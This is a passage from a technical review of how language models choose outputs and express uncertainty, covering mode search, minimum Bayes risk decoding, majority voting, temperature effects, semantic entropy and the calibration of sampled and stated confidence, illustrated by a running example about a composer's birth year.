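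An empty translation can be the most probable output partly because a string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a good translation has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, the whole string has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. An empty translation contains only the end marker, so it is more probable than the good one if the end marker has a probability of 0.001 at the first step. For nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was empty. Forbidding very short translations didn't solve the problem, since many of the most probable translations were then only slightly longer than the minimum. When Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length to that of the human translation, which a real system wouldn't know, exact search did slightly better than beam search, with a BLEU score of 37.9 against 37.0 on the sentences they could process.

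Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the models, but Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the decision to look for the mode. They trained systems to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, drew 1,000 translations of each sentence by plain sampling, and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On sentences held out from the training data, the 1,000 draws covered 16.4% to 57.8% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. On the separate test sentences, they covered 6.9% to 9.1% for German and less than 1% for the other languages. For 41.5% to 87.3% of the test sentences, no translation came up twice.

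The beam search result was also rare, appearing among the 1,000 draws for slightly under half of the German test sentences and for between 4.8% and 8.4% of the others. When an empty translation appeared at all, it came up 1.2 times in 1,000 on average. Because probability was spread so thinly, a tiny change in the model could make a different string the most probable, and Eikema and Aziz called the mode "essentially arbitrary". The samples resembled human translations fairly well in length and word choice, usually more closely than the beam search results did. The distribution therefore contained good information about translation that its most probable output didn't convey.

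### Why a good model can have a bad mode

Aboulalaâ explains the general effect with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it has a probability of only about 1 in 38,000 and is unlike nearly all the sequences that occur, which typically have around ten tails.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) show in *MAP's not dead yet* that a model without any errors can still have a bad mode. Suppose a scientific paper could have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, but a small share ε of the training examples contain one of ten useless texts instead. Each good abstract then has a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰, and each useless text has a probability of ε/10. A useless text is therefore the mode unless ε is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were useless, a perfectly trained model would have a useless text as its mode, but plain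 sampling would return a useless text only about once in a trillion draws. For a short sentence with only 20 equally good translations and ten useless ones, the mode stays good until a third of the examples are bad.

The same reasoning can favour the mode. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A sampled story has ten misspellings on average, but the most probable story has none, because the correct spelling of each word is more probable than any error. Frequent mistakes that all look different therefore show up in samples but not in the mode, which is vulnerable to rare mistakes that always look the same.

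This predicts that modes should be good where few answers are acceptable, and the evidence largely supports it. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) ran exact search on models that inflect words in 90 languages, for example turning the German "Bruder" into its genitive plural, "Brüder". Such tasks nearly always have one right answer. The Transformer model, which has the same kind of architecture as current language models, never had an empty mode. Greedy decoding missed its most probable form only 0.68% of the time, and that form held most of the probability on average. A weaker type of model had empty modes when training data was scarce. For Zarma, with 56 training examples, the mode was empty for 81% of the test words. Poor training can therefore also produce bad modes, so Stahlberg and Byrne were partly right to blame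 the models.

### Modes of general-purpose language models

Yoshida and colleagues also found the exact modes of three 7-billion-parameter language models for 1,000 human-written instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of the instructions with LLaMA, a base model, but for only 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions. Both were tuned only on complete replies. Some of their nonempty modes were also useless. Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the user's prompt, and for 46 instructions Alpaca's was a placeholder for a missing output.

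Most of the instructions for which LLaMA's most probable output wasn't empty asked for a fact with a single answer. The tuned models' most probable outputs were empty mainly on open-ended requests. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) also reports that when an instruction-tuned model's most probable output isn't empty, it is usually of high quality.

More recent measurements on short factual answers show distributions very different from those of the translation systems. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) gave 2,000 trivia questions to the base version of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and sampled ten answers to each. When the answer was two to four tokens long, 30% to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one word for word, compared with about 17% when it was eight or more tokens long. They also used beam search to find ten different answers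 to each question. Those ten answers together held more than 84% of the model's probability for 22.7% of all the questions, and for 30% to 40% of those with answers of at most three tokens.

The most probable string is therefore far from arbitrary when the answer is a name or a year, and Eikema and Aziz's description of the mode fits a paragraph much better than a short answer like "1958". The most probable string can still be less probable than a meaning with several wordings, as "Boston" was, and most of the trivia questions fell short of the 84% mark.

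### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A user who wants a translation doesn't need one particular string, and would be satisfied by any of thousands that say much the same. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding builds this into the choice. It uses a utility function u(y, h), which scores how good the output h would be if y were the ideal one, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility:

ŷ = argmax_h Σ_y P(y | x) u(y, h)

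This is the Bayes act again, with a utility to maximise in place of a loss to minimise. Nobody can add up the terms for all possible texts, so in practice a program estimates the sum from samples. It draws S outputs y₁, y₂, …, y_S by plain sampling and treats each one as a candidate. It then compares each candidate h with every sample, computes the average

(1/S) × (u(y₁, h) + u(y₂, h) + … + u(y_S, h))

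and returns the candidate with the highest average. The samples serve both as suggestions and as stand-ins for the unknown ideal output.

For the composer's birthplace, the result of MBR decoding depends on what counts as a match. If the utility is 1 for an identical string and 0 for anything else, each reply's expected utility is its own probability, so MBR decoding returns the most probable reply, "Boston". Eikema and Aziz (2021) recall this equivalence in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* and point out that exact matching is a questionable standard for translation, since it gives no credit to a paraphrase. If the utility is 1 for the same meaning, each New York wording has an expected utility of 0.55 and "Boston" has 0.35, so MBR decoding returns one of the New York wordings.

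Translation researchers use utilities that give partial credit, such as the share of words that two sentences have in common. An empty translation is then never chosen, even if it is the most probable string, because it resembles none of the other samples. In 2020, Eikema and Aziz applied MBR decoding to just 30 samples per sentence and scored the results with METEOR, which measures overlap with a human translation. On the test sentences, MBR decoding averaged 28.8, beam search 28.6 and a single random sample 22.4. MBR decoding did better than beam search for Nepali and Sinhala, where the models were less certain, and worse for German.

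In their later paper, Eikema and Aziz found that quality kept rising as they increased the number of samples from 30 to 405, whereas wider beams had made translations worse. But comparing 405 candidates with 405 samples takes 164,025 comparisons per sentence. They got better translations from fewer comparisons by scoring 1,005 candidates against only 100 samples. The candidates can come from any source, including beam search, but the samples used to score them should come from plain sampling, because truncated samples and beam search lists gave distorted estimates of the expected utility.

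Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, caution that MBR decoding inherits the faults of its utility function. They cite a finding that using COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, as the utility leads to more errors in names and numbers because COMET is not sensitive enough to such errors. This is a serious weakness for factual answers, since a utility that hardly distinguishes "He was born in 1958" from "He was born in 1961" is little help in choosing between the two years.

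### What the 2025 guarantees cover

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, proved how close the method comes to the best possible output. They judge outputs by their expected utility when the ideal text comes from a human writer rather than from the model. The regret is the best achievable expected utility minus that of the output MBR decoding returns. With probability at least 1 − δ,

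regret ≤ 3√(ln(1/δ)/n) + (36/n)√(d ln d) + 2W

Here n is the number of samples. The proof assumes that the utility lies between 0 and 1 and is computed by multiplying two texts' embeddings (lists of d numbers that represent them) entry by entry and adding up the results. Some similarity measures work this way, but COMET does not. W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the human one, which is roughly the amount of probability that would have to move to turn the first into the second, multiplied by the distance it would have to move.

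The first term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The number of possible texts doesn't appear in the bound, which helps explain how a few dozen samples can be useful even when there are vastly more possible translations. Ichihara and colleagues also report that, in several cases, MBR decoding tends to approach its optimum faster than a search for the mode does.

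The bound guarantees little about any particular output. With embeddings of 768 numbers, the second term alone exceeds 1, the largest possible regret, until n reaches about 2,600. The last term doesn't depend on n. If the model has learned the misprinted birth year from hundreds of websites, more samples will only help identify the answer that the model's mistaken distribution favours.

### Majority voting over reasoning

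Self-consistency, the majority vote over the final answers of several sampled reasoning traces, is a special case of MBR decoding. If the samples end in the answers a₁, a₂, …, a_K, the vote returns

â = argmax_a (number of samples with aᵢ = a)

Bertsch and colleagues show that self-consistency is MBR decoding with a utility of 1 when two outputs have the same final answer, regardless of their reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of an output is the total probability of its final answer over all traces, so the vote estimates the mode of the answer distribution. In the example with three traces, the vote would tend to choose New York, although the most probable trace ends in Boston. This equivalence may explain why self-consistency worked best in its original tests with the settings closest to plain sampling, and worse with outputs from beam search.

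The early gains from voting were large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that PaLM-540B, an early Google model, had an accuracy of 56.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with one chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote over 40 chains.

How many samples a vote needs depends on the lead of the top answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that if N answers are possible and the most probable one leads the runner-up by γ, a vote over K independent draws returns it with probability at least

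1 − (N − 1) e^(−Kγ²/2)

For answer probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the lead γ is 0.20, and the formula guarantees a 96% success rate with 200 draws. With 40 draws it guarantees only 10%, although the actual rate is about 90%. But the number of draws needed does grow in proportion to 1/γ². *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that when two answers are close, a vote over fewer than about 1/γ² draws can fail with non-negligible probability. A lead of 0.02 therefore takes about a hundred times as many draws as a lead of 0.20.

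Adding votes makes the result more likely to be the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that more samples can reduce accuracy on any question whose most common answer is wrong, contrary to the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide* that accuracy only ever improves with more samples. A small vote sometimes gets such a question right by luck, but this almost never happens with a large one. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. At least one attempt was correct for 88% of the problems, but the vote was correct for only 45%, a level it reached after about 64 attempts. The attempts used a temperature of 0.8, so the votes settled on the most common answer at that setting, which may differ from the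 most common answer under plain sampling.

An answer can also win a vote without a majority. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) notes that an answer with only 20% of the samples can win if the other 80% all differ from one another. Bay and Yearick found that wins without a majority are common. The correct answer came up in more than half of the attempts on only 20% of the problems, so most of the correct answers that won had less than half of the samples.

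### What the most probable answer tells a user

For a long reply, the most probable output shows almost nothing about what the model believes. The most probable paragraph may have a negligible probability or be blank, and the text that greedy decoding or beam search returns instead depends on the beam width and how the tokenizer splits words. A fluent paragraph from either method is not evidence that the model assigns its content a higher probability than the alternatives.

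A short reply from greedy decoding or beam search gives the user somewhat more information, but "Boston" could still be the model's second most probable city. A vote over many samples is better evidence of which answer is most probable, but the reply doesn't show how probable that answer is, because votes of 21 to 19 and 40 to 0 produce the same reply. The split measures agreement among the samples, but the user sees it only if the program reports it.

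Printing the chosen string's probability beside it wouldn't solve this. The number would be too low when probability is split among several wordings of the same answer, as with "New York City" at 0.20, and too high when a reasoning trace has already determined the answer.

Giving the most probable answer is still the right choice when the user can use only one answer and every wrong answer is equally bad (0-1 loss). Quizzes, multiple-choice exams and forms that ask for a year of birth roughly fit this description. The program should then maximise over final answers rather than strings, either by voting or by using a format that allows only one wording for each answer. The composer's form should be filled in with 1958 and New York, even though the model gives the year a 60% chance of being wrong and the city a 45% chance. If near misses have some value, as in translation or summarisation,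 MBR decoding with a suitable utility is a better choice than the mode.

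## Sampling one answer or many

When a program takes a vote over answers drawn by plain sampling, the split, such as 21 to 19, estimates the model's answer distribution. The program can therefore measure the model's uncertainty by drawing many answers, although each one is usually less likely to be right than the model's best guess.

### What repeated draws recover

Plain sampling draws each complete reply with the probability the model assigns it, so replies that give 1958 come up at a rate of 0.40, the same as in the answer distribution.

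A single draw still tells the user very little. A model that gives the year 1958 a probability of 0.97 writes "1958" only 2.4 times as often as a model that gives it 0.40. Ten draws that all give 1958 distinguish the two models well, because the first is about 7,000 times as likely to produce them.

Suppose a program draws n replies independently and reports the share that give an answer with probability p. The share equals p on average, and its standard error is

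√(p(1 − p) / n)

If the model gives 1958 a probability of 0.40, the standard error of the sampled frequency is about 0.15 with 10 draws and 0.05 with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. In a sample of ten, 1958 appears two to six times about 90% of the time, so ten draws can show that the model is unsure but not whether its probability is 0.3 or 0.5.

Small samples can also miss less likely answers. Ten draws have about a one in five chance of never giving 1971, which has a probability of 0.15. In addition, the share of whichever answer comes up most often tends to be too high. With two draws of the composer's year, that share is 1 if they agree and 0.5 if they don't, which averages 0.64, although no year has a probability above 0.40.

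The draws must also come from separate requests. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, cites a test of 11 models in which asking for a batch of values in one reply gave different results from asking for one value at a time.

### How temperature and truncation change the frequencies

More draws reduce the standard error, but they can't correct for a setting that alters the probabilities before each draw. The table shows the composer's distribution under four such settings, again with each year as a single token.

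| Setting | 1958 | 1961 | 1965 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 0.5, each probability is squared and divided by the sum of the squares, so 1958 gets 0.16 / 0.285 = 0.56. Top-p with p = 0.8 drops 1971 and divides the other three probabilities by their total, which raises 1958 to 0.40 / 0.85 = 0.47. A thousand draws at temperature 0.5 would give a precise estimate of 0.56, but the replies wouldn't show that the model assigned 1958 a probability of 0.40. Someone who presses "regenerate" in a consumer chatbot has the same problem, because the developer doesn't disclose the settings.

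The size of the distortion also depends on the tokenizer, because temperature acts on tokens rather than answers. If the model writes years one digit at a time, temperature 0.5 gives 1958 a probability of 0.42 instead of 0.56, and raises 1961 to 0.32. Both tokenizers give the same probabilities at temperature 1, where the product of the token probabilities is the probability of the year.

Keeling and Street treat temperature 1 as the only non-arbitrary setting because developers typically train models at that temperature, so its probabilities are the ones that training corrected. Top-p sampling with p = 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged. But Keeling and Street still lack a mechanism that would make a model's credences show up reliably in the frequencies of its sampled answers. Without one, plain sampling is faithful to the answer distribution, but its link to belief remains an assumption.

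Plain sampling can also make answers less accurate when the model reasons at length. Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, took votes over 32 sampled answers from a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the vote was right 38.6% of the time with plain sampling (no truncation), 43.6% with top-p, and 46.7% with a rule that drops every token with a probability below 0.05. They found that accuracy falls as improbable tokens accumulate in a solution. Some of the spread under plain sampling therefore probably comes from chance errors in the reasoning rather than from the model's uncertainty between answers.

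Dropping tokens below 0.05 would leave the composer's four years untouched, since the least probable has 0.15. Li and colleagues also propose a rule that samples normally when the top token has a probability of at least 0.3, and otherwise takes the top token. This raised the accuracy of the vote on GSM8K to 40.6%, but it would badly misrepresent uncertainty. With the composer's distribution, 1958 would still come up 40% of the time. With the nearly even belief, which gives 1958 only 0.26, that year would come up every time, so the less certain model would look completely certain.

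### Grouping answers by meaning

A program can count answers directly when they are years, but when they are sentences it must first decide which ones give the same answer. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the common method of having a second model check whether each of two replies implies the other, given the question. Replies that imply each other go into the same group. "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" are the same answer to a question about whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is, and "Jessica" is a different one.

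The simplest estimate of a group's probability is its share of the draws. Another common estimate adds up P(y)^(1/|y|) over the sampled replies y in the group, where |y| is the number of tokens, and then rescales the groups' totals to sum to 1. The exponent offsets the low probability of long replies, but the result is no longer the chance of drawing a reply with that meaning.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. It is the entropy H of the groups' probabilities, which Yu and colleagues turned into a confidence score, and it rises as probability spreads over more meanings. For the composer's birthplace, the five possible replies have an entropy of 1.53 if each wording counts separately. Grouping the three wordings of New York leaves probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, with an entropy of 0.93. The difference of 0.60 is uncertainty about phrasing, which a user who only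 wants the city can ignore. Semantic entropy doesn't show which answer is most probable, and it isn't a probability itself, so researchers have mostly judged it by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

Grouping sampled answers by meaning can't undo the effect of the temperature used to sample them. Suppose each of the five replies is a single token. At temperature 0.5, the total probability of New York's three wordings falls from 0.55 to 0.44, and "Boston" rises from 0.35 to 0.52. Lowering the temperature favours an answer with one dominant wording over an answer with several, so it can change which city is most probable. According to Lamb and colleagues, semantic entropy in its original form used a temperature of 0.5.

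### Why base models should be calibrated over meanings

Even faithful frequencies are useful to a reader mainly if they track accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why a base model's frequencies should track accuracy even though pretraining scores only tokens. They define a model's semantic confidence as the probability of its most probable group of answers, and ask whether this confidence is calibrated.

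Their argument uses the same kind of rescaling as the one by Kalai and colleagues, but applies it to groups of answers. Suppose the leading answer has a probability of 0.70 on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every string in the leading group by a factor s, then rescaling, changes the confidence to

0.70s / (0.70s + 0.30)

which is 0.60 when s = 0.643. Under the log score, the average penalty per question for placing probability on the right group falls from 0.696 to 0.673, and the relative probabilities of wordings within each group don't change. An overconfident model could therefore have predicted text better by giving less probability to its favourite answers. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general statement: a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind, with a factor that depends on the confidence,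 would lower its loss.

Like Kalai and colleagues, Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that pretraining has already made any improvement that is easy to learn. They have only partial proofs of this. Whether the adjustment is easy depends on what the model can compute before it answers. The model has to lower the probability of an entire group of sentences, but it can only change one token at a time. To adjust the first token correctly, it needs the probability that it will end up with the leading answer, both overall and after each possible first token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these probabilities, a small additional computation is enough to adjust every token.

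This only requires the model to predict which answers it is likely to give, not which answer is right. That is plausible when it answers a trivia question directly, but much less so when it solves a hard mathematics problem with written reasoning, because it would have to predict its final answer before working through the problem. The theory also assumes training on the log score, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards or preferences.

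This partly supplies the mechanism that Keeling and Street ask for, but it connects frequencies to accuracy rather than to credences. It also covers only the leading answer. If a model's leading answer is 1958, with a probability of 0.40, the theory suggests that leading answers with that probability are right about 40% of the time. It does not suggest that second choices with a probability of 0.25 are right 25% of the time. Calibration over all answers would require too many separate adjustments for a model to learn.

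The questions must also resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because its creators chose questions whose popular answers are false. A collection of copied misprints would fail this condition for the same reason.

### Measured calibration, and where it fails

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two datasets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). For each of up to 10,000 questions per dataset, they showed the model five solved examples and drew 50 replies at temperature 1. They asked for a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, written reasoning followed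 by an answer. They then grouped the replies and used a smoothed version of ECE to compare the share of replies in the largest group with how often that group's answer was correct.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A weak model can be wrong on most questions and still be well calibrated if its answers vary widely when it is likely to be wrong. With 50 draws per question, an estimated probability of 0.40 has a standard error of 0.07, so the estimate for any one question is rough, and the calibration result applies to averages over thousands of questions.

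Many of the tuned models were badly calibrated, typically because they were overconfident. The clearest comparison used three related models. The first was the base model Mistral-7B. The second had further training to imitate example replies, which again uses the log score. The third had additional training by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of replies in which one is preferred to the other. The first two were fairly well calibrated, and the third was much worse. The method of tuning therefore matters more than whether a model was tuned at all.

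Reasoning step by step broke calibration in base models too, but in the opposite direction. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often had a fairly small share of the draws. If its share is 0.60 and it is right every time, 0.60 is far too low as a confidence in that answer, but exactly right as a confidence in one random draw, which is correct 60% of the time. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems.

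Nakkiran and colleagues also tested whether these failures occur where a model can't predict its own answers. They gave each of five Qwen2.5 base models a small trainable add-on, and trained it to produce the final answers to GSM8K problems in the same proportions as the original model, but without the reasoning. Where the add-on learned the proportions well, the original model was usually well calibrated. Calibration was worse where the add-on learned them poorly, which happened when the models reasoned before answering and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. This supports the proposed mechanism better than the calibration results alone, because how well the add-on learns predicts the exceptions without using the correct answers.

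### What post-training does to the frequencies

Training on rewards pushes probability towards the best-rewarded answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B during training on rewards for correct mathematics answers. On a set of competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence across problems fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy improved, but the model became highly confident even when it was wrong.

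On factual questions, it is hard to tell how much of the sharpening reflects better knowledge. Requests for a random choice avoid this problem because the right distribution is known. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) sampled a tuned model 200 times on each of several such requests. The model answered 7 in 97% of picks from 1 to 10, 42 in 78% of picks from 1 to 100, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model answered 37 in 52% of picks.

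The comparison with base models suggests that tuning is a cause. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* measured the whole distribution over numbers for 15 base models and their tuned versions, and in all 15 pairs the tuned version's distribution was further from uniform. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes earlier work from the same year in which models concentrated more on one answer after every stage of post-training, although they described the requested distribution correctly.

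Larger commercial models can behave the same way. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for random integers from −10 to 10 in English and Chinese. Claude 4.6 returned the same integer every time in both languages. Kimi K2.5's answers were nearly uniform in English, but it always gave the same integer in Chinese.

These results fit Wagner and Abend's distinction between a response and a belief about events. They show that a tuned model can describe a distribution accurately in words even when its own samples don't follow it. A model that picks 7 in 97% of its draws can still correctly state that each number should have a 10% chance, so treating its answer frequencies as credences would be badly misleading. A request for a random number differs from a factual question, though, because there is no fact to be unsure about.

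### Recovering calibrated probabilities

If tuning sharpened every distribution in the same way, a higher temperature would reverse it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried this on an Anthropic model trained with human feedback. The model's probabilities looked very poorly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three evaluations. They described this as a quick experiment and warned that heavier reward training might distort calibration in ways no temperature could fix.

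In the composer example, reward training with β = 0.1 raised the probability of 1958 from 0.40 to 0.81. Raising the temperature to 3.8 nearly restores the original distribution, changing the four trained probabilities to 0.40, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.16. The match is close because the years have the same order by reward as by original probability. If training had moved 1961 ahead of 1958, no temperature could have reversed that, because temperature never changes the order of the tokens.

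High temperatures also raise the probability of everything else in the vocabulary. Suppose 50,000 irrelevant tokens each have a probability of one in a billion, or 0.005% in total. At temperature 2.5, they would take about 87% of the draws. Kadavath and colleagues mostly tested calibration on questions with lettered options, where a program can compare the options' probabilities and ignore all other tokens, which someone sampling free text can't do.

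*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) found both limits in samples from several models at temperatures from 0.5 to 5. For Qwen3-14B, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 reduced the distance from the target distribution only from 0.246 to 0.209. For Qwen3-4B at temperature 5, almost no outputs were valid answers. Training the models to match target distributions worked better than any temperature that still produced a usable share of valid answers.

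A temperature fitted to data can still help with ordinary questions. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes fitting a temperature to questions with known answers from the more common practice of users adjusting it to get more varied text. Lamb and colleagues fitted one temperature for each of three tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then drew ten answers per question and grouped them. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using each group's share of the draws as its probability.

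| Temperature | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Fitted | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

SQuAD gives the model a passage that contains the answer, while the other two datasets make it answer from memory. The fitted temperature did best on all three and improved calibration on the two memory tests, where calibration at temperature 1 had been poor. It beat two methods that were more complicated, including one that sets a separate temperature for every token. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the complicated methods fit the many filler words, which carry little information about the answer.

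Temperature 1 is the only setting that reproduces the tuned model's own distribution, but it had the lowest AUROC throughout, meaning its samples were the least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The improbable tokens that Li and colleagues found harmful may be part of the reason. When the temperature is fitted to improve calibration, the resulting answer frequencies are no longer the model's own.

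Lamb and colleagues also varied the number of draws from 5 to 25 for a Llama model. AUROC hardly changed, while calibration improved up to about ten draws and then began to level off. The share of draws that give the most common answer is biased upward in small samples, which would produce this pattern. A handful of draws may therefore be enough to rank questions by how doubtful the answers are.

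*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) goes further and treats the model's probabilities as instrument readings that need calibrating. In its medical example, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, and a reworded prompt changes these to 0.20 and 0.40. The total for urgent care is 0.60 both times. But 0.60 is still a probability of words, and comparing it with cases where the right probability is known might show that it corresponds to a 0.51 probability that the patient's state is urgent.

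Dixon works with the logarithms of the ratios between the grouped probabilities. He collects these log ratios in a list λ, collects the correct ones in a list ℓ, and fits

λ = Bℓ + d

on cases where ℓ is known, then solves for ℓ in new cases. Temperature scaling of the grouped probabilities would be a special case, since it divides every log ratio by the same number. Dixon's version can also correct a constant bias towards one answer, through d, and errors that mix the answers together, through B.

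He tested this on 520 simulated cases with three possible states and exactly known probabilities, using two small OpenAI models. He fitted the map on 240 cases and held back 100 for the final test. Before calibration, the entropy of the models' word probabilities had almost no correlation with the entropy of the correct probabilities (−0.001). After calibration, the correlation was 0.74. Ranges designed to cover the correct distribution 90% of the time covered it in 94% of test cases for one model and 90% for the other.

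Repeating the measurement would have helped little, because variation between repeated readings of the same case accounted for less than 2% of the squared error. The rest was a stable error that averaging can't remove. Ordinary rewording of the prompt rarely mattered either, and results stayed within a preset margin in 94% of trials for one model and all trials for the other. But placing the evidence before the definitions of the states reduced these figures to 71% and 81%.

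The method needs cases with known probabilities, a fixed list of possible answers and access to the probabilities of whole phrases. A user asking about one composer has none of these. Dixon does not claim to recover a model's "true belief". His calibrated numbers are estimates of what the evidence in the prompt supports, so they could be accurate even if nothing inside the model corresponded to them.

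## Asking the model for a probability

Most users can't see token probabilities, and few will sample fifty answers to one question, but anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is. The reply takes only a few extra tokens. The model generates the stated probability as text, so it depends on the wording of the request and the decoding rule as well as on what the model has learned.

### Ways to ask

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number along with its answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter and a probability from 0 to 100. A model can also state its confidence in words. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to use five words, which they converted to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked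 very slightly better than "low" and "high", so the model presumably learned a code rather than relying on the words' usual meanings.

A user can instead supply an answer and ask the model how likely that answer is to be right. The user can check an answer from another source this way, but the rating depends partly on where the answer appears to come from. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user provides it.

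Kadavath and colleagues used a format called P(True). The prompt contains the question and a proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. A program reads the probability the model gives to "(A)", so the model doesn't have to write a number. P(True) is a token probability, but the token is a verdict on the answer rather than part of the answer itself. "1958" and "He was born in 1958" are both true or both false, so P(True) avoids the problem of probability being split among wordings. Wagner and Abend's objection that output probabilities need not match credences still applies.

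Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding twenty examples mainly improved calibration, and did less to help separate right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues also tried showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. For the composer, the list might be 1958, 1961, 1958, 1965, 1958, which would give the model a small sample of its answer distribution. Including these samples improved the judgements considerably on tasks with short answers, but less on computer programs and worked mathematics.

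They also estimated confidence before the model had given any answer. They added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, using 30 sampled answers to each trivia question. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's AUROC was 0.864. When it had to predict whether it could supply the last word of a passage, its AUROC was only 0.606, and its estimates were far too low.

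### Decoding the number

Suppose a model has written "1958, with a probability of" and gives 90% a probability of 0.5, 60% a probability of 0.3 and 30% a probability of 0.2. Greedy decoding writes "90%" every time. Plain sampling writes "90%" half the time and "30%" one time in five. The mean is

0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 69

which neither rule would ever write.

The Brier score shows what each choice costs. Let Q be the number the model states, m its mean, and p the share of such answers that are right. If Q doesn't depend on whether the particular answer is right, the expected penalty is

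p(1 − p) + (m − p)² + Var(Q)

Sampling has a variance of 0.055 in this example, while greedy decoding and the mean have none. The mean therefore always beats sampling, by 0.055. Whether it beats greedy decoding depends on the facts:

| Share right | Greedy (90%) | Mean (69%) | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.258 | 0.214 | 0.269 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.134 | 0.189 |

It is less clear which number is faithful. If the spread over numerals reflects the model's doubt about its own confidence, the mean of 69% is a reasonable summary. But the spread may instead reflect differences among the numbers that writers would put there, as Wagner and Abend's completion distribution does. In that case the mean averages the numbers of imagined writers and may not correspond to any single confidence the model has.

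Lin and colleagues compared the greedy number with the mean. They first trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, using its average accuracy on each type of problem as the target. They then tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". The calibration error in the table is similar to ECE but uses bins with equal numbers of answers.

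| Format and reading | Several right answers: Brier | Several right answers: calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier | Multiplication and division: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, greedy | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Numbers, mean | 0.215 | 0.146 | 0.150 | 0.189 |
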